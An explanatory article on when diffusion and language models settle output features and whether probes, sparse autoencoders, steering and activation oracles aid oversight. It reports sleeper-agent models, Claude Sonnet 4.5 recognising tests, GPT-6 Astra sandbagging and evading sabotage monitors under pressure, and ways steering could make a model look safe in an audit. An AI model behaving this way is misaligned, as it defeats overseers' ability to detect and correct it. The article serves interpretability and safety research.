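# Does Knowing When and Where a Generative Model Commits to Content Make It Safer or Easier to Control?

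## What does it mean for a generative model to commit to content?

A generative model is a trained computer system that produces new text, images or other data by sampling, which means making weighted random draws. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Both build their output in steps. A chatbot adds one word or piece of a word at a time, while an image generator starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains.

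Features of the output become fixed during generation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "capital letter a". The prompt names no colour, but the finished picture has to show one, and the letter came out dark green. Commitment is the point in generation after which such a feature no longer changes, as measured by a stated test. The word is a metaphor and does not imply that anything inside the model deliberates.

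Researchers can often use a model's internal activity to predict a feature of its output before that feature appears. Many papers propose using such predictions for oversight, in which people or trusted systems detect, judge and stop unwanted behaviour, and for steering, which means changing the output while the model is still producing it. To judge those proposals, readers need some knowledge of how the models generate output and of the tools for looking inside them.

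### How three kinds of model build an output

Most chatbots run on an autoregressive model, which writes one token (a word or word piece) at a time and conditions each on all those before it. Suppose a user types "Name a fruit and its colour". The network processes the request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: to invent some figures, 0.4 for "Apples", 0.3 for "Bananas" and smaller values for the rest. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities. Say it draws "Bananas". The routine appends the word, the network runs again on the longer text, and "are" comes out with near certainty. On the third pass "yellow" gets 0.9. In symbols, the probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a request $c$ is

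$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The colour word appears at the third draw, but the first draw had nearly determined it. If the first draw had been "Apples", the ending would probably have been "red". The routine doesn't change tokens once it has written them, but a model can still give a wrong answer and correct it two sentences later. Anyone who studies commitment in text therefore has to specify whether they are tracking the words or the final answer.

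An image diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step. Its developers mix random noise into real images and train a network to estimate that noise. If $z_0$ is the clean image (in most current systems a compressed version of it), the noisy version at noise level $t$ is $z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) run the generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 50 steps on prompts such as "An apple in a basket". At each step, the network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ from the noisy picture, the noise level and the prompt. The sampling routine removes some of that noise and passes the result to the next step. After the last step, a decoder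 expands the compressed picture into pixels.

At any step one can also work out what the clean picture would be if the current estimate were exactly right:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

Early on, this preview is blurry. The prompt specifies an apple and a basket but not where the apple lies in the frame, so the starting noise and the steps that follow must determine its position.

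A masked diffusion language model applies the same idea to text, using hidden tokens instead of noise. For the fruit question, it might start with four hidden tokens. The network computes probabilities for all four places at once, and the routine fills the places where confidence is highest, perhaps "are" in the second place and the full stop at the end. The next pass fills the third place with "yellow", and the last pass fills the first with "Bananas" or "Lemons". The colour is therefore fixed before the fruit, the reverse of the autoregressive order. Some versions can hide a filled token again and replace it, so a visible word may still change.

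### Layers, positions and steps

Inside each of these systems sits a neural network, in most cases a transformer, which passes its input through a stack of layers. (Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses an older design, the U-Net, with transformer blocks inside it.) Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, often thousands of them, and every layer adds something to that list. In their survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

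$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running list after layer $\ell$, the attention part $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ moves information between positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms the result $h'_\ell$ at each position separately.

"Where" in a model means a layer and a position, and "when" means a step of generation. An autoregressive model adds a new position with each new token, so position and step advance together. In a diffusion image generator they vary independently, because the positions are patches of the picture and each patch has activations at every layer and every denoising step. Yamamoto and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 layers (they call them blocks), and ran it for 28 steps. They took activations after blocks 8, 14 and 20 at steps 6, 13 and 21. Position and step are also separate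 in masked diffusion language models, which revisit a fixed row of token positions at each step.

The time coordinate needs some care. Much of what an image generator's activations hold at one step is carried over from the step before, so a feature that shows up at step 30 may have entered at step 10. For this reason Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, fit a linear prediction of each activation from the one at the preceding sampled step, subtract it, and analyse the remainder:

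$$r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i).$$

What is left over in $r_i$ points to when something new came in.

Some papers also use "commit" to describe what happens across a model's layers as it computes a single token, rather than across generation steps. The logit lens, for example, applies a language model's final output stage to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a provisional next word at each layer. Barez and colleagues describe it as "showing when and where the model commits to specific outputs". Here "when" refers to a layer, and a model can pass through all its layers for the word "Bananas" before it completes a single generation step.

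### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They collect activations $h$ from many runs, label each run with the property (the finished picture shows a red apple, or it doesn't), and fit

$$\hat y=g(W h+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ turns the score into a probability. If the probe does well on new runs, the property is there to be decoded. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may ignore information that a probe can find, and that a probe may have latched on to something merely correlated with the property. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy survives.

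A probe needs someone to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops that requirement. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features taken from a large dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all entries of $z$ at zero, for instance by minimising $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly active features are penalised. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature, and people can name many of them. Tinaz and colleagues ran image-recognition software over finished pictures and labelled a feature "apple" only if the areas where it was active overlapped enough with the apples. Such names are tentative, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no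 causal part in the model's behaviour.

To change an output, researchers can add a steering vector to the activations during generation:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is often the average activation on examples that have the wanted property minus the average on examples that lack it, but it can also be an SAE feature or a probe's weights. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A value that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large badly degrades the output. In an image generator, the effect also depends on the positions where the vector is added. Tinaz and colleagues change the style by adding a feature at every position. To change the layout, they add an object's feature in one quarter of the picture and subtract it everywhere else.

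Activation patching tests which parts of a network affect a feature of the output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Yamamoto and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door" with identical starting noise. If copying the activations of a few components from the blue run into the red run turns the door blue, those components help determine the colour. A probe alone cannot provide this causal evidence.

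The newest of these tools is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the question begins with placeholder tokens, and the experimenter rescales the other model's activations and adds them to the oracle's own at those positions. One test used models trained to play Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without writing it. The experimenters gave the oracle activations from such a model and asked it directly about the word. Oracles are convenient because nobody has to build a new probe for each question, but they fail in ways that probes do not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. It also describes a subtler problem called text inversion,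 in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. Anyone who read the text could answer the same way, so the answer reveals nothing about the model's inner workings.

### Readable, settled and steerable

Papers on commitment often conflate three properties that need separate tests. Let $f$ be a feature of the finished output, such as the position of the apple, and let $s_t$ be all the information the model has after step $t$ (the text so far or the partly denoised image).

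The feature is readable at step $t$ if a predictor given the activations guesses $f$ on new runs clearly better than one without them. Because the prompt alone can provide a lot of information about $f$, Yamamoto and colleagues compared their oracle with the same oracle given no activations, the same oracle given activations from the wrong picture, and an ordinary image-reading model given only the blurred preview.

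It is settled if continuing from $s_t$ with fresh randomness nearly always gives the same result, so that for some value $v$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$

$$P(f=v \mid s_t)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The experimenter estimates this by finishing the same partial output many times and counting how often the feature appears. This is easy with text but harder with images, because some sampling routines, including the usual form of the one Tinaz and colleagues used, draw random numbers only at the start. Rerunning them from any later step produces the identical picture, so every feature would count as settled from the first moment. To make the test informative, the experimenter has to add some noise before continuing, and the definition of "settled" then depends on how much noise is added. Researchers call a short stretch in which a feature goes from open to settled a critical window.

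It is steerable if some available intervention from step $t$ onwards can still give $f$ a chosen value without damaging the rest of the output. Because this depends on the intervention, a failed edit shows only that one method came too late or was too weak, and a better one might still work.

The apple in the basket shows that content can be predictable while it can still be changed. Tinaz and colleagues could predict the rough layout of the finished picture from activations in the first denoising step, when the preview contained no visible trace of the scene. They could also change the layout at that stage. When they raised the "apple" feature in the bottom-right quarter and suppressed it elsewhere, all the apples appeared at bottom right. By the middle of the process, such edits no longer changed the layout but still changed the style, and near the end they changed only fine texture.

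Other combinations are possible. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in all of a hundred reruns, so the refusal is settled, yet Barez and colleagues report that researchers can strongly alter refusal by steering along a single direction in the activations. A feature can also be settled without being readable to a given tool. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that when their oracle answers badly at an early step, the information may be missing or the oracle may be unable to extract it. A probe that is right 70 per cent of the time can be detecting a real tendency while the outcome is still open.

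### Getting the picture one asked for, and preventing harm

Controllability is how reliably someone can give an output a chosen property without damaging the rest of it. With a controllable generator, a user who wants the apple at the bottom right gets it there. Safety means preventing harm, whether from a person who asks for something dangerous, an accident, or a model that pursues aims nobody intended.

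Research on image generators already divides along this line. Yamamoto and colleagues describe one group of methods that monitors generation to keep the image faithful to the prompt, for example by reinforcing an object that is dropping out of the picture or by abandoning a run that is heading for poor quality. Another group steers away from unsafe content or stops a run before the unsafe picture is complete. The techniques are much the same, but mistakes matter more when the goal is safety. If a fidelity monitor fails to notice that an apple is missing, the user has to try again, whereas people may be trying to get past a safety monitor, and a single miss can result in the harm it was meant to prevent.

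Safety and control can also conflict. Someone who can steer a model towards refusing dangerous requests can also steer it towards complying by reversing the sign of the intervention. That person then has more control over the model, but the model is less safe for everyone else.

Unintended aims are the hardest case because the output may look harmless until it is too late. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, which researchers built to behave normally in one context (such as a prompt that gives the year as 2023) and to follow a hidden dangerous policy in another (such as 2024). The Taboo models are a milder stand-in that have a secret word instead of a secret policy. Evidence that a researcher can move an apple around a picture is directly relevant to controllability, but it is relevant to sleeper agents only if the hidden policy also leaves a recognisable trace in the activations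 early enough for someone to act on it.

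## Why might knowing when and where a model commits help oversight and steering?

Suppose a language model that handles a company's payments is about to send money to a fraudster. If the transfer became nearly certain earlier in the run, and this was detectable in the model's activations at the time, a monitor could have stopped the run or a steering method could have changed its course before any money was sent. This argument rests on five premises, and evidence for one may not support the others.

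1. Settling: features of the output are settled at identifiable stages of generation.
2. Early reading: activations show those features before the output does.
3. Accuracy: the reading stays accurate on rare and unfamiliar cases.
4. Intervention: a change made after the reading and before the harm works, without much damage to the rest of the output.
5. Added value: all this gives people more than they already get from inputs, outputs and visible reasoning.

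### What oversight needs and what steering needs

Oversight leans hardest on accuracy, because harmful cases are rare. Let $h$ be the share of requests that lead to harm, $s$ the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{hs}{hs+(1-h)f}.$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of harmful requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be correct. Because harmful requests are rare, developers also have few real examples on which to train the monitor.

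An overseer can act before the outcome is settled and without a precise intervention. A 30 per cent chance of fraud is reason enough to pause the payment, and the intervention can be as crude as halting the run and calling a person.

Steering has almost the opposite requirements from oversight. A user who always wants the apple at the bottom right can add the apple feature on every run without reading anything first. Early reading matters only if the method should act on some runs and not others, for instance when an object is dropping out of the picture. Accuracy also matters less, because the user sees the result and can try again. But the intervention has to produce the chosen value without changing anything else, and it has to do so before the content settles.

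Where a method both reads and acts, the two have to fit together in time. If $t_{\text{read}}$ is the earliest step at which the reading is good enough, $d$ the delay before anyone can respond, and $t_{\text{act}}$ the last step at which the response still works, then the method needs

$$t_{\text{read}}+d\le t_{\text{act}}.$$

Readings tend to improve as a feature settles, but the feature also becomes harder to change. There may be plenty of time to act on a reliable reading in the payment system, because halting works until the transfer goes out, but very little when the feature is the layout of a picture.

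Knowing when and where a model commits is useful only if it adds something the alternatives don't, and those alternatives depend on the user. An overseer could have another language model read the conversation. A user who wants a particular picture could reword the prompt, or generate ten pictures and keep the best. For people whose priority is building better models, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls for decisive evidence that methods based on internals beat the alternatives with minimal additional effort. The comparison has to include methods that don't use the model's internals at all.

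### A useful extra tool, or grounds for trust

The premises can support the weak claim that reading and changing activations is a useful addition to other safeguards. They can also support the strong claim that people have grounds for trusting a model when its activations show no sign of a problem.

Some more invented figures show how far apart these are. Suppose overseers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims. Their test of its activations catches 70 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If the test finds nothing, the chance of deception becomes

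$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.95}\approx 0.034.$$

Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to about 3.4 per cent is well worth doing and is enough to support the weak claim, but it's a poor basis for giving the model control of a power grid. To reduce the risk to one in 10,000, the test would have to miss fewer than one deceptive model in a thousand. Demonstrating that by trial, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take roughly 3,500 deceptive models in a row without a miss. Researchers can build deceptive models for practice, but they can't be sure that these resemble one that arises by accident. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) likewise say of safety engineering in general that going from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and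 evidence.

### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced many of the risks of AI to a single cause, our inability to see how models arrive at what they do. Interpretability research tries to change this, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out the computations inside the models.

He argues that a model's good behaviour proves little when one is testing for deception. He compares behavioural tests to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can teach you something but is obviously unreliable. He makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers now discover a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) only by trying it or watching someone else succeed, but looking inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

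In the long run, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" of models that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei himself bets strongly on five to ten years. He also writes that even partial progress helps, since each advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose problems.

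The evidence in the essay favours the weak claim, and the scan it describes is still a forecast. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the mapped share would be 3 per cent or less. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

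Amodei's scan would examine a whole model for tendencies before release, whereas a reading of commitment tracks when a feature settles in a single run. A scan might reveal a tendency to deceive without showing the token at which the model commits to a particular deception, and a run-time monitor might catch that deception without explaining it.

### Nanda and the turn to pragmatism

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that any such scan will become reliable enough to rule deception out. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the information they lose could be what matters. Researchers also have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. Finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways that the tools do not detect. Nanda thinks black-box tests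 have equally deep problems, so he does not propose relying on them instead.

He recommends a portfolio of protections. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite him for the view that interpretability is best seen as one layer of defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking several protections in case some fail. A probe that takes little compute but misses many cases can still be worth using if it catches some that the other layers miss.

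Late in 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had changed course accordingly. His talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, begins with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but only because it could tell that it was in a test. Researchers took the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test", subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and removed the resulting vector while the model ran so that they could resume testing. This did not require decades of neuroscience-style mapping, and Nanda says bluntly that the field's ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks contributed nothing to it.

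His other example is his own team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the team measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks they learned little from this. They learned more after switching to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models chosen to track a goal that matters later. Sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting new explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. For the payment system, this would favour using a probe to watch for fraud and a sparse autoencoder to look for a hidden policy that nobody has described.

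*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement from within OpenAI's interpretability team, argues against the turn away from full understanding. Its argument bears directly on the accuracy premise. If people know why a safety method works, they have some idea of when it will stop working, but if they only know that it passed its tests, a new kind of model may break it without warning. The essay concedes that full understanding is far off, since every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures its author can devise.

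One commenter replied beneath it that full understanding is unattainable, because a person would have to take in every detail of the model to be sure that no hidden structure undermined the explanation. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* attributes the difficulty to size, since a model that fills a terabyte may have no faithful explanation short enough for anyone to grasp. This is a serious problem for the strong claim but matters much less for early reading, because a probe can predict where the apple will go without explaining anything.

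*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that researchers cannot judge work separately on how much it adds to understanding and how much it improves a safety metric, because the metric ends up dominating. Its example is a tool, closely related to the activation oracle, that describes activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, so the tool adds little understanding, and its reliability as a monitor is doubtful because it can invent details. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more mildly that pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for succeeding at easy proxies and avoiding hard questions about generalisation.

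Nanda says researchers must believe that the tasks track the final goal. This helps only to the extent that they can judge which tasks do. A probe might score perfectly on conversations in which the model writes that it is committing fraud, but miss every fraud that the model doesn't mention.

### Potts's replies to sceptics

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025), responds to several doubts about the field, including the view that large networks are beyond explanation. Potts argues that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. The network itself is deterministic, although the sampling that follows it usually isn't. His argument is a good reason to keep looking for explanations,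 but it does not show that a short one exists.

He lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, in response to those who say it never improves anything. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another family of models, and the study of vision transformers led to a change that improved them.

Potts conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found or fixed the problem by analysing activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely for now on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing, and invest in interpretability for when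 those tests begin to fail.

The Sonnet 4.5 case that Nanda described a few months later comes closer to what Potts was asking for, since the activations helped where behaviour alone had misled the testers. Even so, the case is about repairing a behavioural test. Empirical results are mixed on whether auditors generally learn more from internal tools than from behaviour.

### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

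Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Overseers can read it, or have another model read it, and often find a plan there before the model carries it out. This lets them detect plans early without examining the model's activations, and for several years it has been the natural baseline for any method that uses the model's internals.

Chain-of-thought monitoring has recently become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal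 monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and finds it across most output lengths.

These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its chain of thought revealed less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought.

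The design of the models may also make their reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which activations pass repeatedly through the same layers, so more computation can happen before any token appears. The safety experts it spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

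This strengthens the added-value premise, because the main alternative to reading activations has got worse. It doesn't support the accuracy premise. A model that omits a plan from its written reasoning must still compute the plan somewhere, but a probe may not be able to find it.

### Yang's checkpoints by design

Xiaocong Yang of the University of Illinois argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) that after-the-fact interpretability methods are structurally inadequate for models that take actions in the world, because they explain a computation but cannot audit or correct it before it commits to an output. Instead of better probes, he wants developers to build models that pass through readable checkpoints on the way to each output. People must be able to understand a checkpoint without a separate tool, and everything downstream must depend on it,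 so that changing its value changes what follows.

His example is a customer who asks for a refund. At a known point, the system fills in a field for the refund amount. A neural network computes the amount, but the designers have fixed the field's meaning in advance, so the company can check and correct the amount before anything goes out. The architecture therefore allows early reading and intervention, and nobody has to search for where the system settles the amount.

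Yang presents this as the minimum developers need. A single checkpoint shows only one cross-section of a computation with many steps, so an auditor can't use it to trace a bad output to the step responsible. A chain of thought consists of tokens the model has already produced, so an auditor can reject them but not repair the computation behind them. Making the whole network readable would reduce its capacity too much. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $d$. Networks use these extra directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Giving each concept a direction at exact right angles to the others would limit the network to about $d$ concepts.

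Yang's complaint about timing applies better to circuit tracing, which researchers usually do on completed runs, than to probes, which can read activations while a run is still in progress. A probe can, for example, predict a picture's layout from the first denoising step. Companies already deploy probes of this kind. Yang's stronger objection is that these lightweight tools each handle one type of behaviour and need labelled examples of it. He also cites work by Basu and colleagues in which early reading succeeded, but a range of steering methods failed to close the gap between what a model represented internally and what it output.

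The alternative is still a proposal. Yang admits that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model, and that existing systems of the type he favours work on narrow tasks. A checkpoint also covers only what its designers thought of, so the refund field might hold the correct amount while the model sends the customer's address to a stranger.

### Objections of principle

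Much of the evidence about commitment comes from image generators, which don't try to resist edits. A model with hidden aims might recover from an edit a few steps later, or behave differently when monitored. Defenders of the image evidence can reply that images make it easy to test when content settles and whether it can be read early, because anyone can check the finished picture. Amodei's history of the field partly supports this reply. Early work on vision models found single neurons that responded to cars or wheels. Researchers went on to look for features in language models too, but most neurons there mixed many unrelated concepts, so they needed sparse autoencoders to separate them. Image results can therefore suggest what to look for in a language model, but they are poor evidence of how well a monitor would work against a model that resists it.

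Dual use is harder to answer, because people can also use steering to do harm. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability research. Someone who knows the point at which a model commits to a refusal also knows where to try to prevent it. A developer who wanted a model to look safe in an outside audit could try adding the vector from the Sonnet 4.5 tests instead of subtracting it.

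The usual reply is that such interventions require access to the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can do as much damage by retraining. Dung and Mai describe experiments in which training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code made it misbehave across many other subjects, so published findings about commitment probably add little to what an attacker can do with an openly released model. With a closed model, the company controls the interventions, which raises the question of who oversees the company. Yang accordingly calls for checks and balances on the power to audit AI.

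Partial understanding may also create false confidence. Barrett and colleagues worry about safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing a system. Writing a good one used to show that somebody understood the system. A company under time pressure can now use AI tools to draft a coherent case that nobody involved properly understands. A display of readable commitments could similarly mislead the people who approve a release if they mistake reassuring results for knowledge of the model.

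Barrett and colleagues propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument, and to list what they do not understand. They worked through the method for two scenarios, including a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, but have not yet tried the resulting tests on anyone. The danger is greatest for people who accept the strong claim. Those who treat a monitor as one fallible alarm have less reason to relax, provided they do not cut other safeguards to make room for it.

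That leaves the portfolio itself, which works only if its parts fail on different occasions. The chance that two safeguards both miss a case is

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}).$$

Dung and Mai describe two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, so they protect no better than one safeguard would.

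Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven methods for making models safe. Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the conditions. Representation engineering, their name for extracting concepts from activations and using them to change behaviour, was vulnerable to two: a model that learns to fake good behaviour early in its development, and safety training that generalises badly to new situations. They took this difference as support for including interpretability among the methods used. However, training on human ratings is vulnerable to the same two conditions, and people most want an independent check when a model hides its aims.

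The comparison rests on the two researchers' judgement of each method rather than on measured failures, and it leaves out run-time monitoring. Whether monitoring fails separately from other safeguards depends heavily on how people build them. If people derive a probe and a steering vector from the same labelled examples, both may fail on a kind of deception missing from those examples. A probe and a chain-of-thought monitor are more likely to fail separately, unless the model has learned to hide its plan from both.

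## Why are features of an output often settled in a short stretch of generation?

The argument for reading commitments early depends on the assumption that features settle at identifiable stages. Some well-known incidents fit this assumption. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Claude abruptly stopped writing code and began browsing pictures of Yellowstone. The team that built the language model Phi-4 found that a single token can sharply reduce the chance of a correct answer to a maths problem.

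*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) explains such jumps with one theory for text and image models. As generation proceeds, the likely outputs narrow from larger groups to smaller ones, such as from all pictures of cats to pictures of brown cats. Each critical window is one such narrowing.

### Erasing part of an output and regenerating it

The theory is about the forward-reverse experiment, which erases some or all of a finished output and has the model regenerate it. This can mean adding noise to a picture of a cat and letting the generator denoise it, or cutting off the end of a story about a cat and letting a language model write a new ending. The cat nearly always comes back after a little erasure, but after total erasure the model starts from scratch and may well produce a dog. Generation runs the erasure in reverse, so the amount of erasure at which the cat no longer reliably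 comes back marks the point at which the model had settled on a cat.

The theory applies only when the erasure happens in steps, each of which depends only on what the previous step left. Adding noise to a picture, hiding tokens at random and deleting the last word of a text all qualify, so the same theorem covers diffusion, masked diffusion and autoregressive models. It doesn't cover systems that produce a picture in a single pass.

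The experimenter also has to sort the outputs into groups, such as cats and dogs or right and wrong answers, and needs a measure of how alike two groups look after erasure. Li and colleagues use total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same thing. It also has a practical meaning. Suppose someone sees one sample, equally likely to come from $P$ or $Q$, and has to guess which. The best possible strategy is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, so a distance of 0.1 allows 55 per cent accuracy and a distance of 0.99 allows 99.5 per cent.

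### The theorem and its proof

Let $S_{\text{init}}$ be the brown cats, $S_{\text{target}}$ all the cats, and "rest" everything else the model produces. The distribution of outputs in group $S$ is $p^S$, and $p_t^S$ is that distribution after an amount $t$ of erasure. The experimenter takes brown cats, erases an amount $\hat T$ and regenerates them with the whole model, which gives a distribution $p^{S_{\text{init}},\hat T}$. When will the results still look like cats, but of every colour?

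Enough has to go that erased brown cats look like erased cats in general, and enough has to stay that erased cats still differ from erased dogs. For a small error $\epsilon$, these two requirements set a lower and an upper limit:

$$T_{\text{end}}=\inf\{t:\mathrm{TV}(p_t^{S_{\text{init}}},p_t^{S_{\text{target}}})\le\epsilon\},$$

$$T_{\text{start}}=\sup\{t:\mathrm{TV}(p_t^{S_{\text{target}}},p_t^{\text{rest}})\ge 1-\epsilon^2\}.$$

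Theorem 2 of the paper states that for any $\hat T$ between $T_{\text{end}}$ and $T_{\text{start}}$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p^{S_{\text{init}},\hat T},\,p^{S_{\text{target}}})\le \epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $W$ is the total probability of the rest divided by that of the target group. If cats make up at least half of the model's output and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.17. On this stretch "cat" is settled and "brown" is open. With less erasure, brown comes back too, and the critical window for colour is the transition between the two regimes.

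The proof splits the distance into two parts. The first is the distance between the results of regenerating from erased brown cats and from erased cats of all colours. The two starting points are at most $\epsilon$ apart, and putting both through the same random process can't increase that distance, so the results are also at most $\epsilon$ apart.

Then compare two ways of regenerating erased cats, one with the whole model and one with an imaginary model that can produce only cats. The results differ only to the extent that the whole model turns an erased cat into something else. By Bayes' rule, the average chance of this is at most $\max(1,W)$ times

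$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}\le\tfrac12\sqrt{1-(1-\epsilon^2)^2}\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt2},$$

where TV is the distance between erased cats and erased non-cats. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, had proved an earlier version of the theorem for image diffusion only. That version required every group to consist of smooth, single-peaked clusters, and its error bound grew with the number of dimensions. In one of their test cases, four clusters of points lie on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a standard deviation of 1. Noising for a time $t$ shrinks the distances between the centres by a factor $e^{-t}$ but leaves the spread of each cluster unchanged, so two clusters blur together at a time roughly equal to the logarithm of the distance between them. That time is about 5.3 for neighbours 200 apart and about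 10.3 for the two pairs, which are at least 29,800 apart. When the noise is removed, points noised for much less than 5.3 return to their own cluster, those noised for a time well between the two values return to either cluster of their pair, and those noised for much longer than 10.3 can end up in any cluster. During generation, the model therefore picks a pair first and a cluster later.

### How early a choice can settle

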